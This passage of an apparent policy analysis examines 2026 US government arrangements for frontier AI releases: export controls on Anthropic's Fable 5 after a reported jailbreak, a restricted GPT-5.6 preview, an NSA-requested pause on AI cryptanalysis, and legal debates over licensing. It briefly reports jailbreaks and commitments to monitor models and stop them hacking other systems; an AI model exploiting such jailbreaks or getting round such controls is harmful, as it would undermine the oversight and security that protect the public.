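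The two versions differ in scope. The reporting duty in Lutnick's letter covers any malicious activity, while Anthropic promised notice of significant jailbreaks and misuse patterns. The letter's protocols apply to future models generally, but Anthropic limited early access to models that push the frontier forward and did not say who decides which models qualify. Anthropic's version also includes staff, computing power and an industry standard, which are not among the letter's reported terms and which Anthropic may have volunteered. Lutnick referred to "commitments", but no list of them has been published, so it is unclear whether breaking one of the company's own promises would be grounds for a new order.

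Outsiders can check only a few of these terms. Anyone will be able to read the common standard and the jailbreak framework if their drafters publish them. Security researchers can submit jailbreaks through a programme Anthropic opened on HackerOne, a platform for reporting flaws, and see whether they get an answer. Users can tell when the new classifier blocks a request, because Fable 5 notifies them. Outsiders can't tell whether officials received a model early or heard about a jailbreak promptly unless one of the parties discloses it.

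Several promises would be hard to judge even with full access to the records. Anthropic did not say how many hours "quickly" means or how much computing power a "significant" allocation is, and Lutnick's "diligently" is no more precise. In practice the Commerce Department decides whether Anthropic has kept its promises, and it can reimpose the controls if it thinks Anthropic has not.

### GPT-5.6

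OpenAI was preparing to release GPT-5.6 while Anthropic's models were offline. It had been showing the model to the government for about a month, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, had discussed it at the White House in early June. On 24 June Altman spoke to Lutnick, who wanted to be sure that all the relevant parts of the government had tested and approved the model, according to a source in Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release*.

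The next day, news broke that ONCD and the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy had asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 only to a small set of government-approved partners. Axios called this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. With Fable 5, officials had stepped in after release. This time no one had reported a jailbreak, and the source said officials intervened because the model had "Mythos-like" capability and they wanted to be sure of its safeguards.

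OpenAI rated the danger lower. It said that Sol, the most powerful of GPT-5.6's three versions, was better at helping people find and fix vulnerabilities than at reliably carrying out complete attacks, and fell short of the "critical" level in the company's own risk framework. OpenAI still complied, and on 26 June it opened a preview to about 20 companies, as Axios reported in *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions*. The limit also applied to the two less powerful versions, Terra and Luna, although the reported concern was about abilities at the level of Mythos.

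OpenAI had thought it might need to stagger the release, but it had not expected the government to approve each customer. Axios wrote that the government had approved the participants, whereas OpenAI wrote only that it had shared their participation with the government. OpenAI argued publicly that this kind of process should not "become the long-term default", because it kept the best tools from users, cyber defenders and foreign partners. It described its cooperation as a short-term step while the administration worked out the framework the June order called for.

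CAISI then ran more tests, and OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. On 7 July a source told Axios that the administration had given the company a green light, and OpenAI announced the launch that night. GPT-5.6 became generally available on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began.

In Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6*, a White House official objected to the phrase "green light", insisting that "no such permission is required or granted" and that decisions about timing and scope "rest entirely with the companies". That matches the text of the June order, but it is hard to reconcile with Lutnick's post a week earlier about working to "approve" Fable 5, or with his reported wish for every relevant agency to approve GPT-5.6. OpenAI could have launched to everyone on 26 June without breaking any published rule, but two weeks earlier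 the Commerce Department had forced a competitor's models off the market.

The reports of the launch mention no continuing commitments like those Anthropic accepted, and they do not explain what CAISI tested for, what it found, or whether OpenAI changed anything as a result. Outsiders can verify the dates and the size of the preview, but not whether the 13 days made the model safer.

### Cryptography research

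Officials and developers bargained over who could use Fable 5 and GPT-5.6, which were finished models. The cryptography negotiation concerns what researchers inside the companies may try to discover.

Encryption protects data with mathematical problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly. If someone finds a shortcut, an attacker may be able to read messages or forge signatures even when the software has no errors. Replacing the affected mathematics across the internet takes years, so a shortcut is dangerous as soon as someone finds it, even if the model that helped is never released to customers.

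In July, Anthropic was still publishing such work openly. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how the company's researchers used Mythos Preview to weaken HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and to attack a simplified version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. Neither result affected systems in use.

Later findings were more sensitive. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and CAISI that they were making much faster progress than expected on mathematics that could help to break encryption. They had not broken it, but they believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. VandeHei reports that the administration asked the companies to pause this work and that it is unclear whether all of them did. Intelligence officials feared, among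 other things, that China might steal the results.

The New York Times had reported the request on 3 December. According to Faisal's (2026) summary, *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*, the NSA asked the two companies to stop their cryptography research and leave any further work to a small team that coordinates closely with the agency. The Times relied on unnamed people familiar with the matter. *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026) reports that the NSA disputed the coverage on 8 December. VandeHei's article gives the Times's account some support, but it also relies on unnamed sources.

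According to a report in The Information that Faisal cites, OpenAI's research chief, Mark Chen, had already told staff in mid-November not to use the company's models on mathematics that could undermine encryption. Chen warned that a breakthrough could "melt the internet". He may have been responding to the NSA or acting on his own judgement.

The government's public warnings differed on how serious the threat was. On 2 December the NSA, CISA and ONCD announced that American companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in current use, but said there was no immediate and widespread threat. In a separate notice that day, the NSA called the discoveries "a significant threat" to systems that guard sensitive information. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) notes that Reuters could not immediately reconcile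 the two statements.

Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed in a joint statement on 5 December (Anthropic, 2026) that the discoveries were theirs. Their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The companies wrote that the weaknesses were no immediate threat to the public and did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, newer methods that rest on different mathematics and should withstand quantum computers. They had reported the weaknesses promptly and consulted officials closely on "what to disclose and when". They did not name the affected algorithms.

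The companies had restricted access to the findings, tightened security around their most capable models and decided not to publish their methods or the exact dates of discovery. They were also adding safeguards to the models they sell and those they use internally, to stop people using them to find new attacks on common forms of encryption. They planned to move their own systems to post-quantum cryptography by the first half of 2027, years earlier than previously planned.

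They did not announce a pause or mention that anyone had asked for one. They argued that testing a model's cryptographic abilities before release gives defenders time to act, which suggests they mean to carry on. Still, their promise about internal models may come close to what the NSA reportedly wanted. If those safeguards work, most employees will no longer be able to use the models to look for new attacks, and only people with an exemption will be able to continue the research. The companies have not disclosed who is exempt or whether the NSA has any say in it.

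To support their position, the companies cited Shafi Goldwasser, a cryptographer at MIT and winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) argues for careful disclosure but against slowing the research. Cryptographers trust a system because it has survived many attempts to break it, so fewer attempts would leave people relying on weaker evidence. Goldwasser also argues that nobody can assume such discoveries will stay within one country or a few laboratories. If American researchers stop, others may find the same weaknesses and keep them secret. EconoTimes' *Goldwasser Urges Faster Post-Quantum Preparation as AI Advances* (2026) adds that she does not think the recent findings show that current encryption is failing, though she wants organisations to prepare faster.

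Her argument is strong against a long or general halt but weaker against a short pause on the most dangerous line of work, because defenders can start replacing vulnerable systems before anyone finishes an attack. They already have the warning and the new standards. A more complete attack would add some urgency but also give thieves something worth stealing. The value of a pause depends on how soon others could make the same discoveries. If foreign researchers are a few months behind, a pause gains little, since even Anthropic and OpenAI need until 2027 to convert their own systems. If they are several years behind, it could cover much of the changeover. Neither the companies nor the government has published an estimate of how far behind they are.

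A pause in research is also very difficult to verify. Millions of people could see that Fable 5 had gone offline, but only employees, and perhaps the NSA, would know whether a team had stopped working on a mathematical problem. Section 3 of the June order does not help, because it covers access to models before release and has no procedure for limiting research.

VandeHei claims more broadly that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and that the administration has "rejected or pulled back several models". He compares this to "a secret regulatory regime" and approves of it. He does not name the models or describe how officials rejected them, so the claim needs more evidence before anyone relies on it. If he is right, the White House was wrong to say in July that release decisions rest entirely with the companies, and there have been negotiations the public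 has never heard about.

### The three cases compared

| | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 | Cryptography research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Amazon's report of a jailbreak in Fable 5 | Officials' view that the model had "Mythos-like" abilities | The companies' own reports of weaknesses in cryptography |
| Instrument | Export control letter from the Commerce Department | Request from ONCD and the White House science office | Reported request from the NSA, which disputes the reports |
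| Conditions | Stronger safeguards, early government access, notice of jailbreaks and malicious activity, cooperation on future models | Preview for about 20 approved companies, with CAISI testing before general release | Reported: a pause, with further work left to a small team. Announced: restricted access to findings and stronger safeguards |
| Duration | Controls from 12 to 30 June; Fable 5 back on 1 July | 26 June to 9 July | Private talks from the summer; no end date announced |
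| What was published | Anthropic's statements and Lutnick's post; reporters saw his letters | OpenAI's announcements and a White House denial that it gave permission | Government warnings of 2 December and the joint statement of 5 December, without methods or names of algorithms |

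## The case for negotiated access

The White House explained its reasoning in a fact sheet published the day Trump signed the June order, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It argued that private American companies lead the world in AI, so the government should "partner with innovators – not stifle them". It contrasted this with what it called the Biden administration's top-down approach. Its stated goal was to get "the best and safest tech" into use rapidly, so it treated speed as part of security.

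Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, has defended the order several times since. At the Black Hat security conference in August, he said that the administration had tried to avoid making it regulatory and that officials wanted defenders to have the technology "as quickly and at scale as possible" (CyberScoop, 2026). In September he described governments as "buying time" in a race between innovation and security, and he thought AI had exposed old weaknesses in computer systems more than it had created new ones (Starks, 2026). If he is right, the flaws exist whether or not anyone releases the model, and defenders should spend any head start fixing them.

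Cooperation can also bring in knowledge that the companies lack. A developer knows its own model well but doesn't normally see classified intelligence about what foreign hackers can do. Microsoft's *AI Safety Can’t Wait* (2026) similarly argues that government expertise and sensitive data are especially valuable for the most advanced models, whose abilities may be new and whose risks people understand less well. In the talks over Fable 5, for example, CAISI and the NSA reportedly got Anthropic to go beyond its first changes. Trump has been less confident about outside inspection. He told reporters in September that it was "very hard to have somebody to come out and get into these models" (quoted in Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). That is a reason to leave testing to the companies, which is hard to reconcile with an order that has the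 NSA judge models.

Officials can change negotiated terms quickly. CAISI renegotiated its 2024 testing agreements without a vote in Congress, and a spokesperson described the partnerships as "ongoing" in Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). Congress has struggled to keep up. According to Duball, House Speaker Mike Johnson said that technological change and "elusive" consensus had "rendered obsolete" the proposals of the House's AI task force. This is good evidence against writing technical details into a statute, but weaker evidence against having a statute at all, because Congress can leave the details to an agency that updates them.

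The claim that cooperation does not slow developers down is harder to accept. The public waited 13 days for GPT-5.6 after its preview began, and Fable 5 was offline for 19 days. Both periods were short compared with the 90 days in the draft order, but neither company could have planned for them.

Outside the administration, supporters tend to call the arrangement a reasonable start. BGR described the voluntary framework as "a workable starting point" but acknowledged that some people would disagree with the 30-day period. Sean Cooksey, also of BGR, added that the industry still feared a voluntary system would later become mandatory.

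A second voluntary agreement got a similar reception in the autumn. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that on 29 September Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed what Trump published as "The White House Accord on Super Intelligence". The accord is mostly about the companies' own conduct. They promised outside audits, a board-level committee to review progress, and internal controls to monitor their models and stop them from hacking other systems. Trump called the accord "morally binding", and nobody announced a way to enforce it. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta said "this is a start". *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026), written for the libertarian Cato Institute, judged it "in many ways a positive step" that left other questions unanswered.

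### What the developers accept

The leading developers broadly support testing but are less comfortable with officials approving their customers and with learning the rules during a launch.

On the evening it took Fable 5 offline, Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the government should be able to "block unsafe deployments" through a statutory process that is transparent, fair, clear and grounded in technical facts. This would give officials more power than the June order does.

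Anthropic objected partly to the standard applied in June. It suspects that no developer can yet make a model fully resistant to jailbreaks, and it argued that if one narrow jailbreak justified a recall, new releases would essentially stop across the industry. Anyone who makes safeguards a condition of release has to decide how much failure to tolerate. Anthropic tries to ensure that jailbreaks are either narrow or take a lot of resources to find, then watches for attacks and shuts them down, which is why it requires 30-day retention of Fable customers' data.

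OpenAI complied with the request over GPT-5.6 and gave a practical reason, calling the limited preview "the strongest path to broader availability in the coming weeks" in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026). According to *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026), the company said it shared customer names and the government gave feedback, and it presented its situation as voluntary, unlike Anthropic's. OpenAI publicly objected to making this arrangement the default, and Quartz (2026) reported that Sam Altman told employees the company did not see a government-curated access list as sustainable. OpenAI asked for "a repeatable process" but did not specify whether Congress should create it.

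The same announcement contains a decent argument for releasing a model in stages. OpenAI acknowledged that benchmark thresholds cannot capture every way people might use a model or combine it with other tools. A preview lets the developer see whether its safeguards stop misuse and whether they interfere with ordinary work. But a developer can run such a preview without officials approving the participants.

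The agreements that Google, xAI and Meta have signed are the clearest guide to their positions. All three joined the September accord, and Google and xAI also have testing agreements with CAISI. Elon Musk reportedly objected to the withdrawn draft order, but probably to its terms rather than to testing itself, since xAI had agreed to government testing only weeks earlier.

Microsoft also has a CAISI agreement but was not one of the accord's six signatories. On 8 December it called for legislation, and its executives warned that "the AI sector will not save itself" (quoted in Giella, 2026, *Microsoft warns AI companies can’t be trusted to police themselves*). Microsoft wants government testing of the most advanced models before release to be "mandatory under the rule of law". It would still let governments build on methods that companies have developed, provided that officials keep authority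 over the requirements and the important decisions. Microsoft and Anthropic therefore both support negotiated access but want it backed by law.

### Conditions compared with a ban

Supporters also defend conditional access by comparing it with a ban. Different people have made different parts of this argument, and each part depends on assumptions that a critic could reject.

The first argument for negotiated access is that a ban takes the model away from defenders, who would use it to repair software, as well as from attackers. Mozilla could not have used Mythos to patch Firefox if the law had forbidden anyone to run it. The argument holds only if the model helps defenders at least as much as attackers, defenders install the fixes in time, and the ban makes no exception for them.

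OpenAI's tests of GPT-5.6 Sol partly support the idea that defenders benefit more. The model found bugs in the Chromium and Firefox browsers, along with the building blocks of an attack, but did not produce a complete working attack on its own, though a stronger model might. The assumption about exceptions is weaker still, because a law could forbid general release but let a few defenders use the model, much as Anthropic chose to do with Mythos Preview.

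Another part of the argument is that rivals would carry on if American companies stopped. In September, Trump defended his hands-off policy by pointing to the race with China, even after a series of hacks by AI agents (Johnson, 2026, *Citing China, President Trump doubles down on hands-off approach to AI regulation*). Cairncross also warned against overregulation and urged closer work with industry to counter China (Starks, 1 October 2026, *National cyber director*).

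Competition with China counts against a ban only if Chinese developers could soon reach the same abilities and would not stop if the Americans did. Having the model first must also make American defenders noticeably safer. An international agreement could make the Chinese developers more willing to stop, and Hiscott and Hendrycks describe a new public campaign, Team Human, that demands one. The competition also counts against improvised negotiation. Senate Democrats argued in August that unclear American rules were pushing companies towards cheap Chinese models, according to Gioino (2026), in *Trump meets AI giants, Senate Dems decry ‘unpredictable’ governance*.

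A ban could also leave the government knowing less about the technology. Officials who test American models learn roughly what foreign ones may soon be able to do. They also hear about problems from companies that expect to keep their products. Anthropic and OpenAI told the government about the cryptographic weaknesses they had found, but a company that expected such a report to lead to a ban would have had a reason not to make it. This part of the argument assumes that work would continue abroad or in secret, and that officials would learn less from inspectors than from willing companies. It is a fair objection to a ban without inspections, but a law can require both inspections and reports.

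Conditions are supposed to preserve both the use of the model and the flow of information. They work only if developers keep to the terms, somebody can check that they do, and a failure does limited damage. The unauthorised access to Mythos Preview showed that a list of approved users does not guarantee control. A developer can cut off an online service after such a failure, but it cannot cut off a stolen copy of the model.

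Microsoft proposes tightening conditions in stages. Its proposed legislation would authorize the government in advance to demand more information, testing, safeguards, monitoring and limits on deployment. If necessary, officials could then restrict a company's access to computing power or put the technology under stronger public control. This approach suits dangers that grow gradually but offers much less protection against a single irreversible failure, the kind of danger that motivates proposals for prohibition.

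Even if every assumption holds, the argument does not favour negotiation over law, because a statute requiring tests before release could also leave the model with defenders and keep officials informed. The case for a voluntary arrangement therefore depends on the earlier claims about speed and willing cooperation.

### The foreign investment precedent

The closest precedent comes from corporate takeovers. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), an interagency body chaired by the Treasury, examines foreign investments in American businesses for risks to national security. If the parties can reduce a risk enough, CFIUS can sign a mitigation agreement that lets the deal go ahead on stated conditions. CFIUS describes this process in its annual report to Congress for 2025, the latest available.

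If a foreign company wants to buy an American maker of network equipment, a mitigation agreement with the government might limit which employees can see the designs, keep certain facilities in the United States, require government consent before the business moves its data, and require a government-approved security officer. Some of these conditions resemble the 2026 arrangements with AI developers. A list of trusted partners also restricts who can use a technology, and Anthropic's promise to report jailbreaks resembles the duty to report suspected violations of a mitigation agreement.

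Conditions are much more common than bans. The committee adopted them for 25 of the notices that companies filed in 2025, about 12 percent, and cleared 15 of those after signing agreements. Two notices ended in a presidential prohibition. The power to block also affected seven other cases, in which the parties abandoned the deal when the committee could find no adequate conditions or they refused the ones it proposed.

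The Treasury and at least one other agency monitor each new agreement. They meet the company at the start to settle questions of interpretation, then read its periodic reports and can inspect its premises. Some agreements also provide for independent monitors or auditors. At the end of 2025 the committee was monitoring 234 agreements and sets of conditions. Its member agencies made 40 site visits that year, about one for every six agreements, compared with 79 visits in 2024. On these visits officials interviewed executives and ordinary staff, inspected records and checked who could get into which systems.

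CFIUS can fine companies that break their terms. A November 2024 rule set out its penalties and enforcement powers more fully and let it impose deadlines during mitigation talks, according to Dechert's *2026 FDI and National Security Review*. But CFIUS acknowledges that many violations bring no penalty, and the law firm A&O Shearman found no sign that it had imposed any in 2025, although monitors had found violations. The government can also go to court, and Dechert reported that it did so for the first time in February 2026, when the Justice Department sued two Chinese companies to enforce a presidential order that they sell their interests in Jupiter Systems.

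The annual report lets Congress and the public see how the system works overall. The law requires the committee to publish how many cases it handled, how long they took, what kinds of conditions it used and how well companies complied. Congress also gets a classified version, which includes any recommendations that the president block a deal. Individual cases stay confidential, even the fact that a company has filed. A similar report on AI could give the number of models the NSA had designated and the length of each review without exposing any developer's secrets.

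The administration has its own doubts about mitigation. Its investment policy of February 2025 favours "concrete actions that companies can complete within a specific time" over perpetual obligations, as quoted by A&O Shearman. About 7 percent of notices filed in 2025 cleared with mitigation agreements. Dechert's *CFIUS Annual Report 2026* puts the share at about 14 percent in 2022, 15 percent in 2023 and 8 percent in 2024, and notes that the fall began before the present administration. Anthropic's June commitments look more like open-ended obligations, since they extend to future models and have no published end date.

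The parallel fails mainly because CFIUS acts under a statute, section 721 of the Defense Production Act. CFIUS began in 1975 under an executive order, so supporters of the June order could reasonably hope that it will develop in a similar way. But the committee can now impose conditions as well as negotiate them, and the president can prohibit a deal if conditions are not enough. Most companies file voluntarily, knowing that the committee can also review a deal nobody has filed. In 2025 CFIUS identified thousands of potential cases of this kind, investigated 90, opened official inquiries into 62 and requested filings for nine. The June order gives the NSA no comparable power over a developer that never asks whether its model is covered.

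The statute also restrains the government. The committee has 45 days to review a notice and up to 45 more to investigate, after which the president has 15 days to decide and must announce the decision publicly. In 2025, gaps in government funding paused these deadlines for a total of more than 120 days. Not counting those days, the committee cleared 67 percent of transactions within its first 30 or 45 days, depending on the type of filing. A process set by law can therefore be fairly quick, even if investment reviews are easier to schedule than tests of a new model.

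Companies also gain some certainty. Once the committee has cleared a deal, neither it nor the president will normally reopen the case unless a party made a material misstatement or materially violated its agreement. Anthropic had no such protection in June, when the government imposed export controls after giving what the company had understood to be its approval.

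## The objection that this is licensing without a law

Critics who agree on little else in AI policy say the 2026 arrangement is not really voluntary. Adam Conner of the liberal Center for American Progress calls it "voluntary" in name only. Londoño (2026), in *The White House’s Approach to Frontier AI*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, calls it "a licensing system in disguise". *What Should Be Done* (2026), a post on the site of the Foundation for American Innovation, a technology think tank, describes a "de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime". The post has no byline, but Dean Ball, a former Trump administration adviser, almost certainly wrote it. Willison (2026) quotes from a list of 35 "thoughts" that Ball published the same day under a very similar title.

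The International Center for Law & Economics published *White House AI Order Gets Security Right, but Review Process Needs Guardrails* (2026) on the day Trump signed the June order. In it Kristian Stout, the centre's director of innovation policy, praised the order for rejecting mandatory licensing but warned that a review built on classified benchmarks could become "a de facto gatekeeping regime".

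The critics want different things. Thierer and Chilson (2026), in *What's Worse Than an "FDA for AI"?*, oppose licensing on the model of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and think the country may be heading for something "far worse". Adam Thierer, of the free-market R Street Institute, has little sympathy for Anthropic, and Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* quotes his complaint that the company "relentlessly raised the regulatory temperature in Washington". Conner accepts that a president may sometimes need to restrict a dangerous model, and that the action against Anthropic "may have been legitimate". In *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026), the Brennan Center, a liberal legal institute, wants Congress to consider an independent authority that could license models. All of these critics reject officials making these decisions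 with no statute to guide or restrain them.

### When a request is not voluntary

On 12 June the Commerce Department showed developers that it can take a model off the market by sending a letter. When officials now ask for a delay or a shorter customer list, the company has to weigh what it would lose by agreeing against the risk of getting such a letter, even if nobody mentions one. Reason's *The White House vs. Anthropic's New AI Model* (2026) argues that the disclaimer of mandatory licensing in section 3(c) of the June order "means nothing" if a model that skips clearance can face severe restrictions after release whenever officials feel "spooked".

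The threat can work even if the government is not very likely to carry it out. In the passage Willison quotes, Ball explains that a developer earns back much of the enormous cost of training a model in the first few months after release, before competitors catch up and margins shrink. A company that fought an export control for six months and won could still have lost most of what the model would have earned.

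Several critics consider this worse than formal licensing. Londoño dislikes the FDA's approval process but credits it with technical grounds for decisions, some predictability and oversight by Congress. He adds that a vetting system set up by Congress would require officials to publish their reasons and allow companies to appeal. Ball complains that nobody, including the administration, knows what a developer must do to get approval. Thierer and Chilson compare the suspension of Fable 5 to the FDA suddenly demanding, without explanation, that everyone stop drinking milk.

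"Licensing" therefore slightly overstates what happened. A licensing system tells applicants how to get approval, whereas in June officials had a quick way to refuse it and improvised the rest of the process.

### What refusal has led to

Officials have described their role inconsistently. Lutnick wrote that his department had worked to "approve" Fable 5. A week later, a White House official denied that GPT-5.6 had needed permission and told Axios that any testing or meetings with government experts were voluntary.

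Both statements can be literally true. Fable 5 had been under a licence requirement since 12 June, so Anthropic needed the department's approval to offer it to foreigners, while GPT-5.6 was under no such requirement. But the only legal difference between the two models was that Lutnick had sent Anthropic a letter, and he could have sent OpenAI one too.

Jeffrey Kessler, a senior official at the Bureau of Industry and Security, gave the critics their best evidence. At a House hearing on 14 July, Representative Ami Bera asked whether the government could compel the next developer to come forward voluntarily. According to S&P Global, Kessler replied that developers who bypass the order's process now know the bureau has "tools at our disposal" to restrict their models. He was telling Congress that export controls back up a voluntary process, which is hard to reconcile with the White House's statement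 from the week before.

Developers' experience fits his answer. *Lawmakers demand answers on the administration's Anthropic restrictions* (Duncan, 2026) reports that officials had already considered export controls over the South Korean company's access to Mythos, but held off when Anthropic revoked it. On 12 June Anthropic declined to withdraw Fable 5, and officials imposed the controls within hours. Two weeks later OpenAI accepted a limited preview "instead of the open access launch we were planning on", as Sam Altman wrote in a post quoted by the Center for American Progress, and it received no letter.

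That is a small sample, and the one company that officials penalised was already in a bitter dispute with the Pentagon. The sample also doesn't include a developer that refused testing. Anthropic had let the government test Fable 5 before release and believed it had approval. Officials penalised it for refusing to recall a product already on sale. No developer has publicly turned down a request for early access, so Kessler's remark is the best guide to what would happen to one that did.

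Such a developer would break no rule by refusing, and the June order sets no penalty. The Commerce Department could still send it a letter like the one it sent Anthropic, which threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" for failure to comply, according to the Reuters story in the Miami Herald. The Brennan Center expects developers that go ahead without government approval to risk "legal and financial backlash". But the pressure seems to fall only on the most capable models. Anthropic apparently released a less capable one, Sonnet 5, around the same time without seeking approval.

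Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* (2026) argues instead that companies cooperate because they benefit. Working with the White House lends the leading developers some of the state's legitimacy, and a joint say over who gets early access helps protect their market position. On the day Trump signed the order, OpenAI published a paper on governing frontier AI, and one of its executives told Politico that the company would push for mandatory evaluations.

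This explains the companies' support for testing better than it explains the limits on customers. Altman began his post about the GPT-5.6 preview with the words "Bad news". A company can welcome testing and still feel it has no choice about its launch date.

### Is using a model an export?

The pressure on developers depends on a legal power that may be narrower than the Commerce Department claimed. The Bureau of Industry and Security administers the Export Administration Regulations under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Lutnick's letter of 12 June was an "is informed" letter, a private written notice to one company that it now needs a licence for a particular export.

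Such a letter takes effect immediately, without the public comment period that normally comes before a new rule. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that the bureau had previously used these letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. Kessler told the House committee that the letters do not need sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review export licence applications.

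Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines the two powers Lutnick cited. One is a provision of the 2018 Act that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used it. The other is a regulation about military intelligence users from specified countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. But Lutnick's letter applied to foreign nationals of every country, including allies, and did not explain which military intelligence uses the models would serve.

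The letter could cover people inside the United States because of a rule on "deemed exports". The rule treats the release of controlled technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States as an export to that person's home country. If a company in San Francisco shows controlled source code to a visiting Canadian engineer, the law treats the company as having sent the code to Canada. American citizens and permanent residents do not count as foreign persons.

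Much therefore depends on what counts as a "release". In a 2016 rule, the bureau explained that merely being able to access technology is not a release, because that does not reveal the technology, and that even seeing an item briefly may not be one. The bureau has also classified cloud computing as a service outside the regulations. A Fable 5 user types a request and gets text back without seeing the source code or the weights (the trained numbers that make up the model). Harvard Law Review concludes that calling this a release of the technology is "a considerable stretch".

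The government would likely reply by citing distillation, a way of copying a model's abilities by asking it a very large number of questions and training another model on the answers. Anthropic itself has warned that Chinese laboratories do this to its models. The government could argue that if enough answers can reproduce the technology, giving users access to the model amounts to releasing the technology.

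The regulations' treatment of ordinary software counts against this. Programmers write source code, which people can read, and computers run a translated version called object code. The regulations leave object code out of the definition of a deemed export, even though an engineer can reconstruct source code from it with a lot of work. A user of Fable 5 receives even less than someone who is given object code, because the user gets only the model's answers and not a complete working program.

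How much of the letter would survive in court depends on what the government was controlling. Rozenshtein argues that the weights are the best fit because they are the technology itself. But they stay on Anthropic's servers, so a control on them would affect foreign employees but not customers. It might also shut out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem.

The government could instead control certain answers. The regulations define "technology" to include information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, so an answer that helped a foreign customer build a controlled hacking tool might itself be an export. Harvard Law Review objects that Lutnick's letter named the two models, not particular answers, and specified no controlled item that the answers would help develop or use.

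A control on all foreign use has the weakest legal basis. Export law has not traditionally covered foreigners who use American software over the internet. In January the House passed the Remote Access Security Act to extend the law to remote use of controlled technology, which suggests that many members thought existing law did not adequately cover such use. If they were right, Anthropic could have complied with the lawful part of the letter without cutting off any customers, by keeping the weights in the country and away from its foreign staff.

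There is a case for the government. In *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, the export lawyer Loveless (2026) points out that export controls have always covered intangible technology and software, and that a frontier model is just the kind of capability with civilian and military uses that they exist to govern. Tech Policy Press' *Did the US Government Just Set an AI Export Precedent* agrees that the government can control intangible code, but questions whether rules designed for the transfer of an identifiable item from one party to another can be applied to a service that anyone can call at any time.

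Other powers would not have served the government much better. The Commerce Department could have put model weights on its general control list, but in May 2025 the Trump administration rescinded the Biden-era rule that would have done so. The Treasury has used sanctions law to restrict some cloud services to Russia, but Congress has barred that law's use against "informational materials", which may include a model's answers.

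### What a licensing law would need

A president who wanted an openly mandatory system would need Congress to authorise it. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025), a legal analysis that favours requiring government approval for dangerous models, bases this conclusion partly on the major questions doctrine. Under this doctrine, courts expect an agency to show clear authorisation from Congress before it decides a matter of great economic or political importance.

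A system for approving frontier models would almost certainly count as one. The 2018 Act mentions emerging technologies, which helps the Commerce Department defend a temporary control on exports. It would help much less with a standing power to decide what Americans may release to other Americans. Mark and Scher also worry that agency rulemaking procedures are too slow for AI, which is an argument for negotiation, or at least for a statute that lets an agency move fast.

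A licensing law would then have to comply with the First Amendment's protection of free speech. Courts are especially suspicious of prior restraints, which stop people from speaking or publishing in advance instead of holding them responsible afterwards. Courts have not settled whether limiting a model's release restrains speech, and the closest precedent comes from an earlier dispute over exports.

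In the 1990s the State Department required Daniel Bernstein, an academic, to get an export licence before publishing an encryption program called Snuffle. A federal district court agreed with him that the program's source code was speech. On appeal, according to Mark and Scher, the Ninth Circuit rejected the idea that object code is also speech, because it instructs a machine and communicates nothing to people. The case ended before the Supreme Court could consider it and does not bind other courts.

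By analogy, Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms behind a model but not its weights, which people cannot read. It probably also protects text that people use a model to write. EFF, the digital rights group that fought the encryption rules, argues more broadly that freedom of expression requires access to tools like these, and that depriving the public of the best AI threatens people's rights without making them safer.

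Mark and Scher expect courts to allow an approval system even if the First Amendment applies. They distinguish an administrative restraint, in which an agency applies a set procedure to every applicant, from a "classic" one, in which the government suppresses particular information. An administrative restraint can be lawful because its procedure gives an aggrieved developer some protection. By this reasoning, a statute with published standards and a right of appeal would be easier to defend than what happened to Anthropic, which got 90 minutes' notice by its own account and no explanation of the threat.

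The reported request to pause cryptography research raises a harder constitutional problem than the limits on releasing models. Mark and Scher argue that courts would treat classifying AI research to prevent its publication as a classic prior restraint, and would presume it unconstitutional unless the government showed a direct, immediate and irreparable threat to public safety. Company research may get weaker protection than university research. An order forbidding the research itself, not just its publication, would raise somewhat different questions. Still, the NSA would have good reason to request a pause rather than order one, because if the company agrees, a court has nothing to review.

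### Why Anthropic settled and its customer sued

The legality of Lutnick's letter was challenged in court, though not by Anthropic. On 23 June, Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes drafting and case-management tools for lawyers, sued the federal government in Washington. The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) reports that Legion had built its product on Anthropic's models and that its software team included Canadians working from Canada. Legion called the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential" and asked the court to set the directive aside.

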